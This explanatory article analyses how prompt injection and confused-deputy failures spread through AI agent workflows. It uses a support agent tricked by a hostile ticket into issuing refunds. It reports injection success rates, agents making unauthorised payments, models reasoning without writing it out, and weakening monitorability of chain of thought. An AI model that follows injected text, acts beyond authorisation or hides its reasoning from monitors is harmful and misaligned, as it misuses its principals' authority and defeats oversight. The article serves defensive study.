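# How blurred trust boundaries let application-layer attacks spread through AI agent workflows

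## What is a trust boundary, and what does an AI agent change about it?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on other computer systems, such as answering customers' email, changing database records or writing and running code. Organisations give agents the accounts and passwords they need to do this, whereas a chatbot only returns text to its user. Agents therefore raise a question that computer security has dealt with for decades: which inputs may a program act on, and with whose authority? The usual way to answer it starts by finding the system's trust boundaries.

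A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, so something has to check what passes. Microsoft's *Template*, a form for analysing threats to web applications, defines it as "a location where the level of trust changes". The phrase entered the handbooks in the early 2000s. According to *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the 2002 edition of the programmers' manual *Writing Secure Code* does not mention trust boundaries, while the 2003 edition defines them and illustrates the "chokepoint" that goes with them.

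### An ordinary web shop

In an online kitchenware shop, for example, the customer's browser shows the pages, the shop's server handles the orders, and a database behind the server stores customer records, prices and stock levels.

The browser is on the untrusted side because it runs on the customer's machine, where the customer can alter it. A page may block negative quantities, but the customer can bypass the page and send one directly to the server. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program whose client, the part that runs on the user's machine, checked the login and then sent a change of address. The server assumed the check had happened, so an attacker who altered the client could change an address without logging in. *CWE-602* recommends that the server repeat every security check the client makes.

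The shop's server therefore looks up the price itself, confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and rejects any quantity that is not a whole number. There is another boundary between the server and the database, which accepts queries only from the server's own account. Microsoft lists this arrangement as a typical trust boundary. In the simplest version of this design, the database cannot tell which customer prompted a query. It runs any query that arrives under the right account, so its safety, like an agent's, depends on checks made one step earlier.

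The server's checks sit in the application layer. NIST's *Application Layer*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines this as the part of the internet's protocol stack that sends and receives data for particular applications, such as the web and email. The layers underneath move packets between machines, whatever the packets mean. An application-layer attack therefore targets the program that handles requests, rather than the network or the operating system. For example, a malicious order reaches the shop by the same route as a legitimate one. Network firewalls often miss such attacks, according to OWASP's *Best Practices*, guidance from a web-security foundation, because the attackers target weaknesses in the web application itself.

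Defenders could still concentrate their checks in this layer because every request came through the server. The fields of a form also had a known shape, and Microsoft's form has designers record the length, range, format and type of good data. Developers had also decided in advance what each request could lead to. A change-of-address form could change an address or return an error message, but it could not issue a refund. Attackers did get through, often where a site ran submitted text as code or as a command, a pattern that MDN's *Input validation* identifies behind a number of attacks. But a failure of that kind usually had a definite location in the program, where a programmer could fix it.

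### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, which can only turn input text into output text. The model cannot open a ticket or send an email.

The agent program is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and returns the results. The model and the agent program together make up the agent. Engineers often call the agent program the "harness". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the word similarly and warns that a harness does not in itself isolate anything; isolation depends on the machine it runs on and the controls around it.

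At each step, the model works from its context, which is all the text it receives, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the results of earlier actions. The agent program rebuilds or extends this text each time. Google explains in *Focus on Agents*, its guide to the risks of AI agents, that the user's query joins the developer's instructions and other material, such as stored notes or outside information, in "a single, structured prompt".

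Tools are functions that the agent program offers to the model, such as fetching a ticket or editing an account. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the details, and the agent program carries it out. An agent's connected systems are the services, databases, accounts and machines it can read or change through its tools. Many agents also have a memory, which is text they store and reread in later steps or sessions. A workflow is the whole chain of agents, tools, stored data and services that completes a task.

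The model is only one of these parts. Anthropic argues in *Trustworthy agents* that even a well-trained model can be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### One support ticket, step by step

Suppose the kitchenware shop runs an agent for its support staff, and nobody involved means any harm. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She also says she has moved house and gives her new address. A support employee asks the agent to summarise the ticket and update the account.

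The agent program builds a context from the developers' instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory and the employee's request. The model uses this context to produce a tool call to fetch the ticket. The agent program sends that call to the ticket system under the agent's own credential, receives the ticket and adds its text to the context. The model then produces a second call, for the customer's account record, which is also added to the context. A third call changes the address, and the account system accepts the change because the agent's account has permission to edit customer records. Finally, the model writes the summary, and the agent program may save a short note to memory.

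Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes this cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, over and over until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. With each turn more text enters the context. Just before the address changes, the context holds roughly the following:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | What the writer may decide |
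|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The shop's developers | What the agent is for and what it may do |
| Tool descriptions | The developers, or an outside supplier of the tool | How the tool works |
| The request | The support employee | The task, within the employee's own role |
| A note from memory | The agent, out of earlier material | Nothing |
| The ticket | The customer | Her own address and her own complaint |
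| A delivery notice attached to the ticket | The courier company | Nothing; it only informs |
| The account record | The shop, with fields that the customer filled in | Nothing; it only informs |

On the shop's website, the customer's words would have gone into a "message" box, and no code would have acted on them. The agent can only do its task if her words shape its action, because the new address has to come from the ticket. So the shop cannot protect itself by having the agent ignore whatever customers write. It needs a finer rule that lets the customer change her own address but not give herself a refund or change someone else's account. The standing instructions may state such a rule, but nothing outside the model enforces it unless the shop has also built a separate check.

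MITRE's *CWE-501*, another entry in the same catalogue, defines a trust boundary violation as mixing trusted and untrusted data in one data structure or structured message, which "blurs the line" between the two. An agent's context fits this definition. But the entry describes ordinary programs, in which a programmer can keep validated and unvalidated data apart. An agent acting on a ticket has to give the same model both the ticket and the instructions. Developers can label each piece, and Google notes that they often use special control tokens to mark the standing instructions, but labels help only to the extent that the model follows them. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do.

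The account system at the end of the agent's loop has the same role as the web shop's database. It accepts the change because of the credential and relies on an earlier decision that the change was proper. In the web shop, code that a developer had written and could test made that decision, but in the agent it depends largely on the model's output on that occasion. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifty papers on agent security and its engineering background, makes the same point about agents in general: the sequence of operations is only partly fixed before the program runs, while the actions have real effects under the authority of a user, a machine or an organisation.

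Even with no attacker present, an agent's credentials can let it do things nobody has authorised. In OpenAI's example, an agent processing invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Conventional payment software would stop, because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it finish the job, and attempt the payment. Even if the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, nobody has authorised the company to enter into that contract.

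### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that causes a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model, for example by typing into a chat window, and indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. Indirect injection matters most for workflows because the attacker can reach the shop's agent without an account or any direct contact. Dehghantanha remarks that the user may unknowingly fetch the hostile content.

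The other term, "confused deputy", is much older than language models. It means a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer-timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

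According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the system, but could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody granted the compiler the extra permission. The support agent is in a similar position. It works for the employee, uses a credential from the shop, and handles material from the customer, and its tool call to the account system does not have to record which of them the change is for.

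Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem are distinct but can occur together. Prompt injection is a way of steering a model, and it can happen to a chatbot that has no authority to misuse. The confused deputy problem is a fault in how a system handles authority, and it can occur without hidden text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group openly asks it to delete the firewall's logs along with its normal work, and the agent complies because its own permissions allow the deletion. Both problems occur when an outsider's text steers an agent that holds a powerful credential.

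### The claim

The argument that blurred trust boundaries let attacks spread through agent workflows has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The parts around the model cannot see its reasoning. The agent program receives a tool call and the account system receives a change of address, and neither can inspect why the model produced it.
2. These parts assume that their inputs are legitimate. Text that arrives through a normal channel goes into the context, and a request under a valid credential goes through.
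3. They hold real authority. The agent's credentials can change records, send messages or move money.

Therefore an attack on one input can reach everything connected to the agent.

Chen and colleagues open their review with a hypothetical case in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent problem reports about some software. One report is hostile, and the agent ends up leaking the developer's cloud credentials and destroying the project's history, while the logs show only ordinary-looking tool calls. They regard this as a failure in how the whole system divides up trust rather than a bug in any one component.

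The first premise is dangerous only in combination with the second, because a system with no view of the model's reasoning could still be safe if an independent check compared every tool call with what the person behind it is allowed to do. The third premise determines how much damage is possible, and the word "everything" in the conclusion overstates it. OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, which is the data, systems, actions and destinations within its reach, from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible after controls are applied. For example, if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, requiring a human to approve each outgoing message limits what the agent can send. But the agent has still read the sensitive records, and their contents might still get out through any other permitted path.

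## Why does an agent treat what it reads as legitimate?

An agent relies on two assumptions when it treats its inputs as legitimate. The model treats the text in its context as legitimate because it cannot reliably tell who wrote it, and the agent program treats any tool call the model produces as what the user wanted. These assumptions can fail separately and need different remedies.

### Two assumptions in two places

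Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word. In the kitchenware shop's agent, the developers' instructions, the employee's request and the customer's ticket become parts of one sequence. Any labels that developers add to separate them are tokens too. The model computes its next token from the whole sequence, and nothing in that computation prevents the ticket's tokens from having the same effect as the employee's. Whether the model treats them differently depends on what it learned in training.

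*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, calls this a basic weakness of current models. The survey adds that the weakness is more serious in agents, because they read web pages, emails and database records as part of their normal work.

The designer's second assumption is that the model's output expresses what the user wants. In the simplest design, when the model produces a tool call, the agent program checks only that the tool exists and that the details have the right form. It never compares the call with what the employee asked for.

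That assumption can fail without an attacker, as the invoice example showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which agents worked in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales applications. Each task could be completed safely, but OpenAI made the tasks deliberately hard with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI added its default policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. Because the tasks were so difficult, these rates do not estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use. But an agent program that carried out every call in those tests would have made purchases or payments that no user had authorised.

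Suppose a hostile ticket contains an instruction to issue a refund. The refund goes out only if the model follows the instruction and the agent program then carries out the call. A program that rejected any refund the employee had not requested would block this one, but the model might still write a misleading summary for the employee to act on. If the model never followed customers' instructions, the program would still carry out the model's own mistakes. Research on resistance to prompt injection mostly concerns whether the model follows the instruction, while safeguards outside the model deal with whether the program carries out the call.

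### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen programs confuse data with instructions before. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in a December 2025 NCSC post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that it is dangerous to expect the old remedy to work against prompt injection. He writes that many colleagues with web security experience make this mistake.

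SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's website has a search box, and the server builds each query by pasting the customer's words into SQL code. A customer who types SQL instead of a product name may then change what the query does, and the database may return or alter records that the page was not meant to access. The database is still working as designed, because it received a single string of text and ran the command in it.

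Parameterised queries fix this. The server sends the query with a placeholder in it, and sends the customer's words separately as the value for that placeholder. The command is already set by then, so the database treats the value only as something to look up. This protection holds for every possible input, so the programmer does not have to foresee what an attacker might type. David C describes this as solving the confusion at its root, and gives a hardware example of the same approach, a processor that tags areas of memory with their purpose and enforces the separation.

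He then asks what the equivalent would be for a language model. In his example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs, a candidate includes an instruction to approve the application, and the model follows it. This resembles SQL injection in that the candidate's data has become a command. The difference is that a database engine treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, whereas in a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a likely continuation of all the text so far, so the developer has nowhere to put the CV that guarantees it will be treated only as data.

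The available remedies include detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and highlighting which text is data. All are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

He proposes to classify it as a confused deputy problem instead. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, by making it track whose authority it is using. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and sees no such repair for it. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and assume that a successful attacker will do as much harm as the agent's tools allow. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

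David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection as they put generative AI into most of their applications. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and leaks. The outcome may be worse with generative AI, because web developers had a complete remedy to adopt once they took the problem seriously.

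### How far the argument reaches

The argument is weakest where it moves from "only next token" to "cannot be fixed". A model has no built-in distinction between French and Spanish either, yet it learned one and rarely confuses them. In principle, a model that predicts the next token could also learn to separate an employee's request from a customer's text so well that it almost never failed. David C is careful to write only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated.

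The argument does establish that parameterised queries and training give different kinds of assurance. A parameterised query gives a guarantee that covers even inputs nobody has thought of, while training gives a success rate on the inputs somebody tested. A success rate is good enough for French and Spanish, because nobody is searching for the rare sentence that the model gets wrong. In security, attackers do search for rare failures, and one may be all they need.

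The comparison with SQL also understates the difficulty. In the web shop, the customer's words never need to influence which command runs, so the database can safely ignore any commands they contain, but the support agent has to act on part of what the customer writes. Even if a future model attached an unforgeable author label to every token, the shop would still have to decide which effects a customer's words may have. An employee can also delegate more than usual, for instance by telling the agent to do whatever the ticket reasonably asks. The same sentence in a ticket would then be legitimate on one day and an attack on another, so judging it requires knowing both who wrote it and what effects that person's words are allowed to have at the time.

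The conclusion also applies to the model rather than to the whole agent. David C recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, and he repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading a customer's ticket could do only what the customer could do. An attacker could confuse the model as easily as before but would gain much less by doing so.

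### Ranking instructions and marking text

Developers have two main ways to supply the distinction the model lacks, and they work best together. They can mark each piece of text with its source, and they can rank sources by how much authority the model should give them.

A model's developer ranks the sources of text it reads by authority, in what is usually called an instruction hierarchy. Typically the standing instructions rank above the user's request, and the content of web pages, documents and tool results has no authority to give orders. The developer trains the model on many conversations in which these sources conflict, rewarding responses that follow the higher source. Syed and colleagues describe the model as learning to give more weight to text whose position or special tokens mark it as trusted. The training also has to include many ordinary tasks, because a model that ignored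 everything in a document couldn't summarise it or use it to fill in a form.

Marking, often called spotlighting, happens while the agent is running. The agent program encloses or otherwise distinguishes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise all of it as data. David C reports that Microsoft found several marking techniques that make successful injection harder, and that even putting simple tags around outside content can help. He is much more wary of filters that block known phrases, because an instruction can be worded in endless ways, and he advises buyers to distrust any product that is supposed to "stop" prompt injection.

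In the support agent, marking would identify the ticket as the customer's text, and ranking would mean the model should not follow instructions in it. The model should then ignore a demand for a refund but still update the account with the new address. It has to separate the two within a single message, sometimes within a single sentence.

Early models were bad at telling legitimate instructions from injected ones. Syed and colleagues cite a test by Zhan and colleagues, who ran 1,054 cases of indirect injection on 30 agents with tools. An agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, followed the attacker in roughly one case in four, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction.

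In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), OpenAI describes an automated attacker of the same name, a model it trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI built it partly because human testers could not keep pace and partly because the newest models scored too well on the usual tests for the results to show differences. OpenAI then uses the successful attacks to train the next model, taking care to preserve its performance on legitimate tasks.

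### How often current models follow injected instructions

Rates from different tests are hard to compare because they vary with the setting, the skill of the attacks, the number of attempts and whether the company's additional safeguards were switched on. Syed and colleagues similarly warn that defences act at different layers and that their results are not directly comparable.

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the setting, according to VentureBeat's report of Anthropic's February 2026 figures. In a constrained coding environment, attackers failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a mode in which it writes out more of its reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with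 them. The coding result alone would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of an agent that operates a web browser.

Later models have done better. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the target, in a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic reports had the best result to date on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Overall, however, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 broadly comparable to earlier models in its own tests of malicious attacks on agents.

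OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In OpenAI's own automated tests, which come from the GPT-Red project, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. A harder outside test used 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan on coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, OpenAI estimated the chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts at a scenario at 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

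| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
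| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |

Astra's two results differ partly because of how attempts are counted. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, which is still nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so training had already exposed it to similar attacks. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to how often unfamiliar attacks would succeed.

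Across several models, indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeed more often than direct attacks through the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports this pattern for GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Sol, a companion model to Astra, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. If these are averages per query like Astra's, indirect attacks succeed against Sol about fourteen times as often as against Astra. This matters to a company that chooses a model partly on price or speed, because the headline resistance figure may be for a different model in the same family.

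The gap makes sense given what ranking has to do in each case. In a direct attack, the whole message comes from the user and has the user's rank. With a ticket or a web page, the model has to use the content without following any instructions in it.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A new model may be less resistant than the one it replaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI observed regressions in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the models' refusals in response. Jailbreaks, which get a model to give help it should refuse, differ from prompt injection, but resistance to both comes largely from training, and training one version does not guarantee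 how the next will behave.

### Defences under adaptive attack

Good test results have misled this field before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tailored to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The defeated defences included both marking and special training.

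The developers had mostly tested their defences against a fixed collection of attacks or weak automated ones, and the defences did stop those, so the original evaluations were not necessarily dishonest. But a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it, and the evaluations did not show how well the defences would withstand that. The study also has limits. Its attackers had considerable resources, more than an opportunist sending a hostile support ticket would use, and it tested defences and models from 2025 or earlier. It shows that the defences people relied on then were much weaker than advertised, but not whether a stronger one is possible.

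The developers have responded by bringing adaptive attackers into their own work. With GPT-Red, OpenAI trains models against an attacker that keeps improving, and Anthropic runs 200-attempt tests. Both companies now publish results by number of attempts, which is much more informative than a single percentage, and the improvement from one model to the next on the same test looks real.

This is only a partial answer, though. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so Astra faced a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed for it. Someone who adapted an attack to Astra could expect to do better than 8.5%. The test of Fable 5 did use adaptive attacks, but the model's maker reported the result, and it covers coding, where Opus 4.6 had already done best. The evidence would be more convincing if an outside team with the resources of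 the 2025 study could attack a current model in a browser or an inbox and publish whatever it found.

### Many attempts at a low rate

A customer who writes a hostile ticket and gets nowhere can write another. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, and if *p* stays the same throughout, the chance of at least one success is

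1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 0.21% from OpenAI's own test of Astra, the 0.6% per attempt implied by Gray Swan's result, and the 2.87% reported for GPT-6 Sol, again treated as a rate per attempt.

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 3% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% | More than 99% |
| 2.87% | 35% | 95% | Practically 100% |

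So a model that resists 99.79% of attacks would, on this assumption, probably fail at least once in a thousand attempts. It also matters what a published percentage measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is an average over single attempts, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for repeated attempts, and the result is excellent.

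Even if a model withstands 200 independent attempts at one scenario, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

The figures for Opus 4.6 show roughly how far off the independence assumption is. Starting from a 17.8% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts about 79% after eight attempts and near certainty long before 200, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The simplest explanation is that attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and fail every time in others. Applying the formula to the average across both kinds overstates the effect of repetition.

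The same could be true of Astra. Perhaps 8.5% of Gray Swan's scenarios are easy to break and the rest are nearly unbreakable, so a thousand attempts would break few more scenarios than 15 attempts would. Or perhaps every scenario carries a small risk, and a thousand attempts would break nearly all of them. The single figure for 15 attempts is consistent with both possibilities. The difference matters to the shop because it could find and redesign the weak scenarios if only some were weak, but if all of them carried a risk, it could not call any of them safe.

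Attackers also learn, which pushes the error in the opposite direction. An attacker who sees that a refund did not arrive can change the next ticket, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. An attacker can also send one message to a thousand businesses. If they all run the same model in much the same way, the results will tend to be correlated, so the attacker will usually fail everywhere but may occasionally succeed at many of them at once.

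To keep the chance of any success below 1% over a thousand independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 100,000. Astra's rate in OpenAI's own test is roughly 200 times higher. Better training may narrow that gap, but the shop can also limit the number of attempts. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and he recommends logging enough of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to notice the failures. If a customer's tickets have led to three rejected refund calls in a week, the shop can count those as three attempts and refuse a fourth.

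## How much of the model's reasoning can the rest of the system see?

Counting rejected refund calls helps only if some part of the workflow can identify which calls to reject, and a call caused by an attack may be identical to one an employee wanted. The agent program, the refund system, a second agent and an auditor each receive different information, and that information determines whether they can distinguish the two calls.

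### One refund request, two causes

The customer whose kettle arrived with a cracked lid could get a $20 refund in two ways. In the first, the employee decides that the customer deserves some money back and asks the agent to summarise the ticket and refund $20. In the second, the employee asks only for a summary, but someone has put text in the ticket that steers the model into issuing the refund.

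The model produces the same tool call both times, with the same order number, amount and reason ("damaged item"), and the agent program sends it to the refund system under the same credential. Any check that looks only at the request must therefore allow both refunds or refuse both. A more sophisticated check of the request wouldn't help, because the information that distinguishes the two cases is elsewhere in the workflow.

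| Observer | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The whole context and the tool call, sometimes with written reasoning or a summary of it | Which part of the context led to the call |
| Refund system | The request and a valid credential | The ticket and the employee's words |
| A later agent | A message or a result | The history behind it |
| Auditor | Whatever the workflow logged | Everything else, often including the context |

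The agent program has the most evidence about the model's reasoning. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a consultancy's guide, points out that every context passes through the agent program before it reaches the model, and every tool call passes through it before taking effect. The premise that the surrounding parts cannot see the model's reasoning is therefore too strong if it means that the agent program has no information about where a call came from. In the second version of the afternoon, the program holds an employee's request that never mentions a refund and a call to issue one. It can list everything the model read, but it cannot determine which of those texts produced the call.

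Some providers also return the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Others return only a summary, which may leave out a crucial sentence.

The refund system has much less information. Its credential check correctly identifies the shop's support agent in both versions, but Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether that software should be allowed to make it.

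A later agent may have even less information. Suppose the support agent hands refunds to a finance agent, which receives a message that a customer is due $20 for a damaged lid. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes this problem in Agent2Agent, a widely adopted protocol through which agents delegate tasks. An agent uses another agent's results but cannot see its model, memory or tools. The protocol establishes identity only for each connection, so when one agent passes a task to another, each can identify only its immediate caller. A service further along has to decide on a request without information about who started the task or which agents handled it.

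Standards for signed chains of delegation already exist, but Lotfi and Karim object that the agent protocols treat them as optional. A signed chain would stop an outsider from posing as the employee. But it would look the same in both versions of the afternoon, because each time an employee started the task and the support agent passed it on, and the chain doesn't include the ticket's text.

### Logs in which nothing looks wrong

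An auditor reviewing the workflow afterwards can see only what someone chose to record. *Day 26｜Agent 做錯事後，Audit Log 應該記 Prompt 還是 Action？* (r00t4dog, 2026), a post by an engineer on a Taiwanese technology site, gives an example similar to the shop's. An employee, Alice, asks a customer-service agent to look up an order, arrange a replacement if necessary and send an email. The model reads an outside instruction in a customer note and replaces the email's internal recipient with an external address.

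Afterwards the team finds two log entries. One records that Alice asked the agent to handle order 4821, and the other records that the service account sent an email successfully. Both are accurate, but neither shows when the address changed, who approved the change, or whether Alice's instruction covered sending email.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar outcome in procurement. In their scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool, gains a purchasing agent's broad permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, which delays detection.

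An investigator might ask the agent why it issued the refund. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) argues that the agent's confident answer is of very little use in a dispute, where people first want to know who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. The model generates its explanation afterwards, from whatever text it has at that point. If it mistook the ticket's text for what the employee wanted when it issued the refund, its explanation may well repeat the error.

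Better records would close part of the gap. Darinor says that when reviews of agent incidents begin, usually nobody can establish what input the model received, why it picked a tool or whose authority it acted under. A stored copy of the context at each step would show what input the model received. The shop would have to keep that copy itself, because OpenAI retains API data for 30 days by default, and under some customers' terms it retains none.

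r00t4dog would link seven records under one task identifier: the request, the delegation, the agent's plan, the policy decision, any human approval, the action the software really sent, and its outcome. In Alice's case, comparing the plan with the action sent would help narrow down where the address changed. The model's written reasoning is not among the seven, and r00t4dog says that auditors should not treat it as required evidence.

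### Reading the model's reasoning

Others place more hope in written reasoning. Before issuing the unwanted refund, the model might write that the ticket calls for a $20 refund and that it will issue one. A monitor, typically another model, could read this as it appears and stop the call. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside existing safety methods. It also warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so it advises developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

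More recent models give reason for that worry. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

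Fuller written reasoning would not solve a problem specific to prompt injection. The model may write "the user wants a $20 refund" and be accurately reporting how it arrived at the call, even though it has mistaken someone else's text for the employee's wish. The reasoning would then be complete and faithful, and could be word for word the same as if the employee had asked for the refund. To find the mistake, a monitor would have to check what the employee typed, which the agent program had from the start.

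The model's internal activity underneath the text consists of long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic's researchers developed to turn activations into sentences. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original numbers, so the description has to carry much of the information in them.

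This method can reveal things that the model never writes down. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction, not directly faithful explanation. The descriptions became more informative during training, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

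Lindsey says the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The kitchenware shop probably couldn't run such monitors itself. If it uses a model through a provider's interface, the activations stay on the provider's machines, and the shop depends on whatever monitoring the provider does.

If such monitors worked perfectly, they could show that the model issued the refund because of a sentence in the ticket. That would be much better than relying on the model's own account, but it would not show whether the employee had left that decision to the agent.

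### Tracing an action back to its inputs

Provenance is a record of which inputs influenced which action. Unlike written reasoning or activations, much of it comes from ordinary software around the model. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026), an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, argues that without this record, investigators can reconstruct what an agent did but cannot reliably establish what influenced it. Goli wants the record to include where each important input came from, when the agent retrieved it, which agent used it, and whether it affected a decision or entered memory.

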